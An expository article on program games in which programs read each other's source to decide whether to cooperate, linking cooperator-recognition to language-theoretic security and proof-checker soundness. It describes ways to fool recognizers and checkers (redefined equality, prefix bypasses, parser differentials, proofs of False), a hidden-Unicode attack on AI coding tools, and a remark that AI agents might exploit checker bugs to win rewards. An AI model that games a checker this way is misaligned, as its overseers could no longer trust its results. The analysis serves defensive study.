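# Attacks on the code that source-reading programs use to recognize cooperators

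## How programs cooperate by reading each other's source code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the source code of the other programs as input and outputs an action for its player. Researchers use these games to model parties that can inspect one another before they act, such as software agents trading on a shared platform, smart contracts, institutions with public bylaws, or AI agents whose code other agents can read. Inspection can sustain agreements that would otherwise fail, and the standard example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

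In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, call the following payoffs the traditional set. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are usually written T = 5 (the temptation to defect), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the "sucker's payoff"). Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two self-interested players get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In the ordinary game, neither player can make cooperation conditional on what the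 other is about to do, but a program that reads the other program's source code can at least try to.

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the idea its present form, though R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had both described the central trick in the 1980s. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, where no player can raise their expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium with programs in place of actions. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, just as mutual defection is an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

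The cooperative equilibria depend on a recognizer, the routine that inspects the opponent's source code and decides whether to treat it as a cooperator. A false acceptance occurs when the recognizer accepts an opponent that will defect. The accepting program then gets 0 and the opponent gets 5, which is 2 more than it would get from mutual cooperation, so players have an incentive to write source code that fools recognizers. A false rejection occurs when the recognizer rejects an opponent that would have cooperated. If that opponent's cooperation was conditional, both players get 1 instead of 3.

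### Comparing the text

The simplest recognizer checks whether the opponent is an exact copy:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return C
    return D
```

Here `my_source` is the program's own text. Either the rules of the game supply it, or the programmer writes a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source.

If both players submit CliqueBot, both comparisons succeed and each player gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, the texts differ, so the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz extended the construction beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, showing that a program equilibrium can yield any payoffs the players could reach with independently chosen (possibly random) strategies, as long as each player gets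 at least what that player could secure against opponents trying to punish them. The program used in this result also compares texts, and it plays the punishing strategy against any player who submitted a different program.

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which will cooperate in return, so it makes no false acceptances. It does make false rejections. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one changed comment is enough to make it defect against an otherwise identical program. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, who named CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), expected a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect against each other. A list of approved source codes can be added, but then someone has to work out which programs belong on it before the game starts.

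### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues proposed a program that does some of that reasoning for itself. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. (Peano Arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers; logicians can encode claims about what a program outputs as claims about numbers, so it covers programs too.) In pseudocode:

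```
def FairBot(opponent_source):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        return C
    return D
```

This is not quite a program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) analyse a version that limits the length of the proof. They call it DUPOC, short for its rule, "defect unless proof of cooperation". Later work uses the name DupocBot.

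```
def DupocBot(k, opponent_source):
    claim = "the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)"
    for s in all strings of at most k characters:
        if proof_checker(opponent_source, s, claim):
            return C
    return D
```

The loop goes through every string in alphabetical order and passes each one to a proof checker, a program that decides whether a proof is valid. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so a practical version would need a more efficient search. The number k is DupocBot's budget. A budget is the limit a program sets on the steps, time, memory or proof length it uses to inspect its opponent.

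When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. That depends on whether the other finds a proof about the first, which appears to create a regress that no finite proof could contain. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the proof search would run out and the program would defect.

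In fact both copies cooperate, and the reason is Löb's theorem. Take a proof system that includes Peano Arithmetic, and a statement P. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. (One might expect the system to prove that conditional for every P, since it only expresses trust in the system's own proofs. By the theorem, it can do so only for statements it can prove anyway.)

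Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots, following a proof by Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first", and let □X mean "X has a proof".

1. From the code of the first FairBot, □B → A: if there is a proof that the second cooperates, the first finds it and cooperates. From the code of the second, □A → B.
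2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half. Combined with step 1, this gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Steps 1 and 2 use nothing except the source code and elementary logic, so Peano Arithmetic can prove their conclusion.
4. That conclusion is exactly the conditional in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P. So Peano Arithmetic proves "A and B".

The proof that each program is looking for therefore exists, so both find it and cooperate. Critch and colleagues extend this result to DupocBot with a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof lengths, provided k is large enough for the proof to fit. The argument doesn't depend on the two programs having the same text, so two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, whereas two CliqueBots written in different languages would defect.

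Löb's theorem can also lead programs to defect. Critch and colleagues define CupodBot, which reverses the default by cooperating unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Two copies of this apparently more generous program defect against each other because, by Löb's theorem, each finds a proof that the other defects.

### Running the opponent

A programmer who had never heard of Löb would probably just run the other program and see what it does. A recognizer that works this way is a simulator. The naive version fails against its own copy, because each program starts a run of the other and neither ever gets to an answer. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs it with a small amount of unconditional cooperation:

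```
def eGroundedFairBot(opponent_source):
    with probability e:
        return C
    return run(opponent_source, input = my_source)
```

When two copies meet, each returns C at once with probability ε (written `e` in the code) and otherwise runs the other. This chain of runs stops with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the answer of the one it ran, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's previous move.

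*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls the program above εGroundedFairBot. Its general form, εGroundedπBot, feeds the simulated action into a policy π that need not copy it, so it can also turn other strategies for repeated games into programs. Cooper and colleagues see a practical advantage of simulation over proof search. If the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be hopeless, but one can still run it.

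The price is that εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε even against a program that always defects, so some false acceptance is part of the design. How large can ε be before this becomes worth exploiting? Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives an upper limit of 2/3, but for a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4. With T = 5 the limit is 1/3. To see why, suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with probability q, independently in each run. Then εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the expected payoff of the player who deviated works out as

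1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

At q = 1 the payoff is 3, the same as for honest cooperation, and q = 1 is the best choice exactly when ε ≤ 1/3. Constant defection (q = 0) earns 1 + 4ε, which exceeds 3 only when ε > 1/2. So as ε grows, the first deviation to become profitable is defecting occasionally while cooperating nearly always.

Oesterheld's 2022 note also shows that DupocBot and εGroundedFairBot cooperate with each other, despite working so differently. CliqueBot defects against both.

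### The guarantee and the software behind it

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Critch and colleagues give a short proof that DupocBot is unexploitable for every k. DupocBot cooperates only after the checker has accepted a proof that the opponent cooperates. If the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only what follows from the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, then the proved statement is true, because those axioms are true of the natural numbers. The opponent therefore does cooperate.

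This is a strong guarantee: if the proof system is sound, DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, however clever or malicious the opponent's author may be. It gives no protection against false rejection, though. An opponent may fully intend to cooperate, but if its code is too tangled for a proof of length k, DupocBot defects. A stranger case comes from Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, who show that in their proof system DupocBot defects against CupodBot at every budget while CupodBot cooperates. (DupocBot collects 5 in that match, so a false rejection does not always hurt the program that makes it.)

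Barasz and colleagues assume that Peano Arithmetic is sound, which few mathematicians would dispute. The proof by Critch and colleagues relies instead on the soundness of a piece of software, the function `proof_checker`. This is the only function in their paper that they leave unwritten, with a comment describing what it should do. They list a working DupocBot as an open problem and conjecture that two copies could run, halt and cooperate on an ordinary retail computer.

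Duclaux and colleagues have since made much of the theory more rigorous. They fix a concrete proof system, prove it sound, and derive DupocBot's unexploitability in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. But DupocBot's search in their framework is a mathematical condition that succeeds if a proof of length at most k exists. Carrying out the search would be computationally impractical, so they prove what the programs would do without running them. The theorem applies to an ideal checker that makes no mistakes. A real agent has to call an implementation, so the guarantee holds only as far as that implementation matches the ideal.

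The older theory sets aside other practical problems in a similar way. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program halts, and gives malformed programs a payoff so bad that no player would submit one.

Proof assistants are programs for writing and checking formal proofs, and their designers have long had to deal with the gap between a logic and its implementation. Most of the code in a proof assistant such as Lean, Coq or HOL helps the user find a proof. A much smaller core, the kernel, checks the finished proof step by step against the rules of the logic. A bug outside the kernel may therefore prevent the user from completing a proof, but it should not produce a false theorem. Duclaux and colleagues rely heavily on this design. Language-model agents wrote most of their roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, and they treat none of that output as trustworthy in itself, because the kernel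 checks every theorem. They do have to trust an existing library of formal logic and ten definitions of their own, since the kernel cannot check whether a definition captures what its author meant.

A simulator instead depends on an interpreter, a program that reads and executes other code. The simulator's answer is reliable only if the interpreter runs the opponent's code just as the machine running the actual game will. The interpreter must also keep the opponent's code from interfering with the simulator.

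The kernel and the interpreter are each only part of a program's trusted computing base, which is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. DupocBot's includes the kernel, the code that turns the opponent's source into a formal statement, the compiler that built them, the operating system and the processor. εGroundedFairBot's has the interpreter instead of the kernel, and also includes the source of random numbers. CliqueBot needs little more than a string comparison and a reliable copy of the two texts, which is an advantage over the other two programs, although a stray comment in the opponent's source can stop it from recognizing a cooperator.

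## The opponent's source code as untrusted input

An opponent's source code reaches the recognizer as a string of characters, and whoever wrote that string gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the recognizer mistakes a defector for a cooperator. Web browsers, mail programs and certificate checkers also have to interpret text from strangers, some of whom would profit from a misreading, so computer security has decades of experience with the problem. Little of that experience comes from program games, so most of the lessons carry over only by analogy. The exception is a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and argued beforehand about how to fool each other's recognizers.

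### Input as a formal language

The most systematic treatment of untrusted input is language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) ask programmers to treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a precisely defined set of strings. The input-handling code is then a machine that decides whether a string belongs to the set, which they call a recognizer. The recognizers in program games fit this description, and their language is the set of source codes that will cooperate.

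One LangSec rule, "Full Recognition Before Processing!", is that a program should check its whole input, and reject it if it is invalid, before any other code acts on it. The input language should also be as simple as its purpose allows, and the code that checks it should have no more computational power than the language requires. Two programs that read the same input should interpret it identically.

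*The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) describes "shotgun parsing", a common practice that breaks the first rule. The programmer scatters checks through the code that processes the input and hopes that one of them will catch each bad case. By the time a late check fails, the program has already acted on part of the invalid input, and its state is hard to predict. A recognizer would have this flaw if it began running an opponent's functions before it had finished scanning the text for suspicious ones.

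Momot and colleagues also reviewed the 47 vulnerabilities reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. They estimate that better input handling would have averted 35 of them, so most of the bugs apparently had nothing to do with cryptography. They attribute 13 of the 35 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing input that the library should have rejected. These are retrospective judgements by people who advocate the method, and nobody knows what new bugs a rewritten OpenSSL would have had.

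The rule about computational power comes from viewing an attack as a program that runs on the target's own code. The program is a crafted input, and its instructions are the bugs and little-known features of the code that handles the input. Security researchers call this accidental computer a "weird machine". Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011), in *Exploit Programming*, urged theorists to study how hackers find and program such machines. Input-handling code that can perform more computation gives an attacker more to build with.

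The Chomsky hierarchy gives a scale for this power. It ranks languages by the simplest kind of machine that can recognize which strings belong to them.

| Class of language | Machine it requires | Can an algorithm decide whether a string is valid? | Can an algorithm decide whether two grammars define the same language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton (fixed memory) | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | The same plus a stack, for nested structures | Yes | Yes |
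| Context-free | A stack machine that may have to guess | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | Turing machine with memory proportional to the input | Yes, but it can be very slow | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Unrestricted Turing machine | No | No |

LangSec writers recommend staying within the first two rows. For the classes in the lower three rows, no algorithm can check in general that two parsers accept the same inputs (a parser is the code that works out the structure of a text). For the class in the bottom row, no algorithm can even reliably separate valid from invalid input. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith (2026) add in *Seventy Years of Parsing* that, for the third row, an algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars assign the same structure to every text, although it can't decide whether they accept the same texts.

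Even full validation can fail if the definition of "valid" is wrong. In *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021) describe a correctly formatted photograph that made some Android phones restart endlessly when set as wallpaper, because the phones' conversion code could not handle one pixel's colour values. They also concede that, as far as they know, developers have adopted little of language-theoretic security (LangSec).

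### When two parsers disagree

X.509 certificates show how a disagreement between parsers can cause harm. A certificate links a website's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site, and browsers trust that signature. So the authority's software and the browser both have to read the name, usually with different code.

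As Sassaman and colleagues recount, Dan Kaminsky and two of the LangSec founders compared how different libraries parsed certificates. When a certificate contained several names in one field, OpenSSL returned only the first. Internet Explorer also accepted later names, and a wildcard at the end made Firefox accept every name. An attacker could therefore request a certificate whose first name was their own obscure site and use it to impersonate a bank. A second flaw involved a null character, which some programs treat as the end of a string and others don't. According to Momot and colleagues, the comparison found more than 20 such parser differentials.

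None of these attacks required breaking the cryptography. The authority could even have done its job properly, since it correctly verified the name its own software displayed.

The Android "Master Key" bugs are a closer parallel to a program game. A Java component verified the signature on an application package, and a C++ component installed the application. The two parsed the package differently, so an attacker could have one program verified and a different one installed. Momot and colleagues report that the fix eventually included using the same parser for both. A recognizer faces this danger whenever it reads the opponent's source with one parser and the game runs it with another.

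Researchers still find bugs of this type. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas presented PickleFuzzer, a tool that compares three implementations of pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine, and people often share machine-learning models as pickle files. The tool found 14 new discrepancies between the implementations, four of which could get a malicious file past security scanners like those on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

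### What no recognizer can decide

A recognizer that parses its opponent perfectly still has to work out what the opponent will do. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Cooperating with the recognizer is a property of a program's behaviour, not its text, so no recognizer can classify every possible opponent correctly.

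For program games, there is a short direct proof. Suppose some recognizer R always halts with a correct answer. Then anyone can write this program, which uses a quine to get its own source:

```
def Contrarian(opponent_source):
    if R(contrarian_source) == "cooperator":
        return D
    return C
```

Contrarian defects if R classifies it as a cooperator and cooperates if R classifies it as a non-cooperator. R is wrong either way, so no such R exists.

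Nobody has a reason to submit Contrarian, because it can end up cooperating with a program that defects against it. But less perverse programs cause similar trouble. For example, an opponent might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) and cooperate once it finds one. Predicting whether it will cooperate requires settling the conjecture.

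The problem remains even with a time limit. The 2013 tournament stopped each program after 10 seconds, so anyone could find out whether a program would cooperate by running it. But the recognizer has to work within the same 10 seconds, and if it finishes early enough, Contrarian has time to run it and do the opposite of what it predicts.

Recognizers get around Rice's theorem by checking properties that are easier to decide. CliqueBot checks the opponent's text, which the theorem doesn't cover. A recognizer can also check whether the opponent returns C within 10,000 steps by running it for that long. DupocBot can determine whether a proof of at most k characters exists because there are only finitely many strings to try.

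These tests still make mistakes about cooperation, but their designers can choose which kind. DupocBot, for example, defects whenever it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. Suppose someone builds Contrarian around DupocBot's recognizer. If the proof checker is sound, the search finds no proof that Contrarian cooperates, because finding one would make Contrarian defect and the proof false. Contrarian then cooperates, so DupocBot errs on the safe side by rejecting a cooperator.

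Removing the limit makes the test one-sided in a different way. Lucas and colleagues distinguish a decider, which always answers, from a recognizer in the computability theory sense, which confirms every member of a language but may run forever on other strings. The set of programs that cooperate has a recognizer, which runs the program and waits for it to return C. But the set has no decider, so it belongs in the bottom row of the Chomsky table.

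### How much power each kind of inspection hands over

LangSec's advice to give away as little computation as possible suggests a ranking of recognizers, from the least generous to the most.

| Recognizer | What the opponent's author controls | Computation involved |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Where the first mismatch comes | One pass over the text |
| Checking a supplied proof | Every step that the checker examines | Depends on the proof and the logic |
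| Bounded proof search | The claim that the search tries to prove | Up to exponential in k |
| Simulation | The instructions that the machine runs | Anything that fits in the budget |

CliqueBot accepts exactly one string, so a finite automaton can do the check by comparing characters in order and stopping at the first difference. The opponent's author controls only where that difference occurs.

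In a proof-based scheme, the opponent can save the recognizer a search by attaching its own proof. Several people discussed this before the 2013 tournament, and one argued that flawed proofs were no threat because a program could ignore any proof it failed to verify. That holds if the checker is correct, but a proof checker is much larger than a string comparison, and its input now comes from the adversary. Recognizing valid proofs also takes more computational power than LangSec recommends for handling input. A typical logical step goes from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", so the checker must compare two copies of A. No context-free grammar can do this for formulas of unlimited length, as Lucas and colleagues show for the simplest such language, a string followed by a copy of itself. A designer can keep the syntax of proofs simple and leave these comparisons to later code, but that code must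 also be correct.

Whether bounded proof search is more exposed to attack than proof checking depends on the measure. DupocBot generates its own candidate proofs, so the opponent can't choose the exact string that reaches the checker. But the opponent's source is part of the claim DupocBot tries to prove, and a short program can trigger an enormous search. Proof search is therefore more exposed by LangSec's measure, which is the amount of computation the input can cause. A practical version would be even more exposed, because it would need extra code that reads the opponent's source to decide where to look for a proof.

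Simulation gives an attacker the most power, because the recognizer runs the opponent's code by design. The attacker doesn't need a weird machine when the recognizer already provides an ordinary one. Momot and colleagues are pessimistic about making this safe. One of their examples is Elasticsearch, a search server that let users submit scripts in a general-purpose language and tried to filter out dangerous features. The filter missed one, which let attackers run any code on the server.

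The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Ethereum charges a fee for each operation, which limits how long a program can run but not what it does in that time. In 2016 an attacker drained much of the fund through a recursive call that its programmers had not foreseen. A simulator's budget likewise caps the number of steps the opponent's program can run, but leaves the choice of steps to whoever wrote it.

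### What a failed inspection costs

Inspection can fail in four ways. The recognizer may accept a defector (false acceptance), reject a cooperator (false rejection), or give no answer. The opponent's source may also take control of the inspecting program and determine its action (takeover).

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table determines the loss from each of the first three, but the loss from giving no answer depends on the rules. In the 2013 tournament, a program that returned neither C nor D got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for playing against a defector. The table below applies that rule to the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

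| What happens | Inspecting player gets | Opponent's author gets | With correct inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 0 | 5 | 1, 1 |
| False rejection of a conditional cooperator | 1 | 1 | 3, 3 |
| No answer, opponent defects | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| No answer, opponent cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3, 3 |

A false acceptance costs the inspecting player 1 point and a false rejection costs 2. If the mix of opponents were fixed, each false rejection would therefore do twice as much damage. But false acceptance also changes what opponents want to submit. Suppose an attempt to deceive the recognizer succeeds with probability q, and otherwise leads to mutual defection. The attacker expects

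5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q,

which beats the 3 points for honest cooperation when q > 1/2. A deterministic recognizer with public source code makes this an easy decision. The attacker can test the deception in advance, so q is close to 0 or 1.

Under the 2013 rules, a defector doesn't raise its own score by stalling its opponent, since it gets 1 either way. The organizer chose the rules with this in mind. One participant pointed out that stalling still helps in a tournament because it lowers a rival's score from 1 to 0.

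Within a single match, a takeover can do no worse than a false acceptance, which already leaves the inspecting player with 0. But the attacker may also be able to read private data, alter later matches or damage the machine, and a payoff table includes none of these harms. Programmers can reduce this danger by writing the recognizer in a memory-safe language, which prevents a program from reading or writing memory outside its own data. Wallach (2025) warns in *Parsers*, a LangSec workshop talk, that a buggy parser in a safe language can still be bad for security because other code relies on its output to make decisions. In a program game, memory safety doesn't protect against false acceptance.

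### From exact comparison to looser matching

CliqueBot does well on three of the four counts. It never falsely accepts an opponent, as long as the text it compares is the text that the game runs. An attacker could take it over only through a bug in the few lines that read and compare two strings. A huge source file might exhaust memory before the comparison starts, but checking the length first prevents that.

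CliqueBot does about as badly as possible on false rejection. Every program has infinitely many variants that behave the same way, and CliqueBot rejects all of its own. A participant in the 2013 discussion noted that one can produce such variants mechanically by encrypting a program and adding a routine that decrypts and runs it.

Before the 2013 tournament, one participant proposed a looser test. Players would put a shared opening in front of whatever strategy they liked. Each program would cooperate if its first 117 characters matched the opponent's, and otherwise it would run the player's chosen strategy. The participant expected all players who used the opening to cooperate with each other.

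Another participant replied that a program could keep those 117 characters and still avoid their effect. The example was a C preprocessor directive, an instruction that rewrites program text before compilation, redefining TRUE as FALSE. The objection is right, although the example does not fit perfectly, since such a directive affects only the text after it and the tournament used Scheme, not C. A Scheme function returns the value of its last expression, so an author can close the shared conditional after character 117 and add an expression that always gives D. The opening then has no effect. If n other players use it honestly, the cheat collects 5n points from them, compared with 3n for honest use.

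In LangSec terms, the 117-character test validates part of the input and then trusts all of it. (A further suggestion in the same discussion, to cooperate with any program that contains a certain long number, was weaker still. Anyone can paste in a number.)

The idea works if the recognizer parses the complete program and checks that it is a single conditional, with the agreed test as its condition and C as its first branch. The second branch can be anything, because two programs of this form will cooperate without ever reaching it. The recognizer must also check that each name in the condition has its usual meaning. Someone in the 2013 discussion described a program that appeared to cooperate whenever 1 equals 1, but had first redefined the equality function to always return false. The entrant it was meant to fool replied that his code analyser would have caught this, because it expanded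 the program into a standard form and recorded which names the program had redefined. He added that he still had to work out whether an arbitrary condition was true, which was hardly easier than the original problem. Requiring one agreed condition avoids that difficulty.

Searching for forbidden text does no better than searching for approved text. Another proposed program would defect if the letter D appeared in the opponent's source and cooperate otherwise. But an opponent with no D in its source can still defect by copying the letter from the source code it receives as input. Web developers made a similar mistake when they tried to block malicious database queries with regular expressions. As Sassaman and colleagues explain, these describe only patterns that a finite automaton can match, so they are too weak to validate a language like SQL. The remedy there is to define a small, safe subset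 of the language and generate a parser for it.

Adding normalization to CliqueBot can introduce a vulnerability. The recognizer strips comments and spaces from both programs, perhaps renames the variables in a standard way, and compares the results. The normalizer has to parse the text, and it may parse it differently from the interpreter that runs the game. If the normalizer deletes something as a comment and the interpreter runs it, the recognizer will accept a program that matches its own only because that code was removed.

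iPhones had a flaw of this kind in 2020. Ali and colleagues explain that iOS used at least four parsers for the files that list an application's permissions, and that these parsers disagreed about where certain malformed comments began and ended. An application could hide extra permissions in text that one parser skipped and another read. They also describe a device that refused access to forbidden file paths but failed to recognize a path with a doubled slash. Later code ignored the extra slash and opened the file. Invisible characters are another source of trouble. von Hippel and Miyazono (2025), in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, cite an attack that used hidden Unicode characters in configuration files to make AI coding tools write malicious code, while people reading the files saw nothing unusual.

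The fix that worked for Android, using the same reading of the text for checking and running, also works here. The game's organizer can normalize every submission, give the normalized text to the other players, and run that same text. If each recognizer normalizes submissions itself, the program it checks can still differ from the one that runs.

### Restricting what opponents may write

LangSec researchers have begun to apply their approach to messages between software agents. Von Hippel and Miyazono argue that large language models create two parsing problems, because developers ask them for output in fixed formats and let them call external tools by writing special commands. At one company that routes requests to language models, about 21% of requests involved structured output and 33% involved tool calls. Developers usually write the parsers for such output piecemeal and run them inside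 the main application without isolation.

O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, goes further and designs a language for agents around LangSec principles. Every CBCL message belongs to a deterministic context-free language, including messages in which one agent teaches another new vocabulary. New definitions must obey three rules:

- A definition may not refer to itself, directly or through others.
- It must declare limits on its resources, with fixed maximums such as 64 levels of nesting and 8,192 characters of expanded text.
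- It may not redefine any of the eight core message types.

The last rule prevents an agent from redefining a core message type, as the program in the 2013 discussion redefined the equality function. O'Connor proved in Lean 4 that adding definitions under these rules keeps the language deterministic context-free, and derived a working parser from the proofs. The faster Rust implementation has no such proof, so O'Connor tests it against the verified parser. He acknowledges that implementations may still differ in areas like Unicode handling.

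CBCL's guarantee covers how an agent reads a message, but not what the agent does next. An agent can send a well-formed message promising to cooperate and then defect.

The obvious objection to using such a language in a program game is that it is too limited. CBCL definitions have no loops or recursion, and O'Connor lists adding up the items on an invoice among the things they can't express. They couldn't express DupocBot or εGroundedFairBot either. A recognizer that accepts only such simple programs excludes the sophisticated opponents that made recognition worth attempting.

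O'Connor calls the limit a deliberate trade-off and says that agents should handle anything more complex in code outside the message layer. This is not enough for a program game, because the outside code would then choose between C and D. A better reply is that the recognizer needs a simple text to read, but the rest of the opponent can be complex. In the repaired version of the 117-character scheme, the second branch can hold any program. An opponent of any complexity can also attach a proof that it cooperates. No algorithm can decide which programs cooperate, but an algorithm can check whether a proof is valid, so the opponent's author has to find the proof.

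Tennenholtz's result suggests that restricting programs to a simple language sacrifices little in theory. His programs had no loops, and they could still reach every payoff covered by his theorem. But they did so by comparing texts, so the players had to agree on a text beforehand. Recognizing cooperators by proof requires less agreement, but the opponent has to be able to produce the proof. A large neural network probably can't, and a recognizer that requires a proof will reject the network even if it would have cooperated.

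## How a proof checker comes to accept a false proof

An agent that relies on proofs supplied by its opponents can be very short:

```
def CertificateBot(opponent_source):
    claim = "the opponent cooperates with CertificateBot"
    proof = the proof attached to opponent_source
    if proof_checker(opponent_source, proof, claim):
        return C
    return D
```

With a sound checker, CertificateBot is unexploitable for the same reason as DupocBot. With an unsound checker, the guarantee fails completely. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, and proof assistants have a built-in rule that turns a proof of False into a proof of any statement. Suppose an attacker knows one way to get a proof of False past the checker. The attacker can then:

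1. write a program that always returns D;
2. attach the proof of False;
3. add a final step that uses the rule to conclude "this program cooperates with CertificateBot".

The checker accepts the proof, so CertificateBot cooperates and gets 0 while the attacker gets 5. The proof of False does not depend on CertificateBot or the attacker's program, so it works against every agent that uses the same version of the checker.

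CertificateBot's loss depends on how many opponents know about the bug. If a share p of them exploit it and the rest are honest conditional cooperators, CertificateBot averages 3(1 − p). A program that always defects gets 1 against both groups, so trusting the flawed checker is better than never cooperating as long as p is below 2/3. But once the bug is public, every player who wants the higher payoff has a reason to exploit it, and p rises towards 1. Until then, CertificateBot plays exactly as it would with a sound checker, so a good record is weak evidence that the checker is sound.

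### When the agent searches for the proof itself

DupocBot ignores attached proofs and tries every string of up to k characters, so nobody can hand it a false proof. On paper this makes things worse. If a false proof fits within k characters, the search will reach it without any help, and DupocBot will cooperate with every opponent, including a defector whose author has never heard of the bug. (CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects, would defect against everyone.)

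No real computer can run that search. With an alphabet of 64 characters there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ strings of length 100, and 100 characters is short for a formal proof. A practical search follows only promising steps, so it would find the bug only by accident, which seems unlikely for the bugs described below. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, the three ways to prove False that the release closed all needed deliberately constructed input.

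A search that is rewarded for any accepted proof might exploit a bug in the checker instead of finding a valid proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reports that some people began to wonder whether AI agents would do this when the real proof took too much effort. But he writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try it without an explicit request.

The opponent can also make the checker more likely to accept a false proof, because its source code is part of the statement that DupocBot tries to prove. How much influence it has depends on how the recognizer translates source code into logic. If the recognizer turns the opponent's data types into data types of the proof assistant, the opponent's author is in effect writing declarations for the kernel to process, and two of the bugs below are in the code that does this processing. Storing the source as a plain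 string, inside definitions that the recognizer's author wrote in advance, prevents this. The opponent can still choose which calculations a proof has to go through, for example by multiplying enormous numbers. If the search uses the opponent's source for hints about where to look, those hints can lead it towards a bug. This argument is based on the design of the programs, not on experiments.

### What the kernel has to get right

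Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, also wrote *What is the kernel?* under his GitHub name, ammkrn. *What is the kernel?* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery for building and checking expressions in Lean's logical language, though even this minimum is a lot of machinery.

The kernel's basic job is type checking. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of type "natural number". A proof of "if A then B", for instance, is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement.

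2 + 2 and 4 are different expressions, but Lean treats them as the same because 2 + 2 computes to 4. Logicians call such expressions definitionally equal. The kernel tests for definitional equality by unfolding definitions and computing until the two sides match or it has nothing left to try.

Users can also declare inductive types, which are data types defined by a list of constructors. The natural numbers, for example, have two constructors, zero and "the successor of". From the declaration, the kernel generates a recursor, a general principle for induction and recursion on the type, and rules for computing with it. Mario Carneiro explained in the Zulip Chat Archive (2021) that the kernel recognizes inductive types, quotient types and definitions, and that they all add computation rules. So users can change what the kernel later counts as equal by declaring a type. If the kernel generates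 a bad rule, it may count 0 as equal to 1.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz procedure halves a positive whole number if it is even, multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. The conjecture is that this eventually reaches 1 from any starting number. Mathematicians have been unable to settle it for most of a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean's official kernel and nanoda both accepted it. The proof contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step, and *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) notes that it showed no dependence on axioms. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the flaw as issue #14576.

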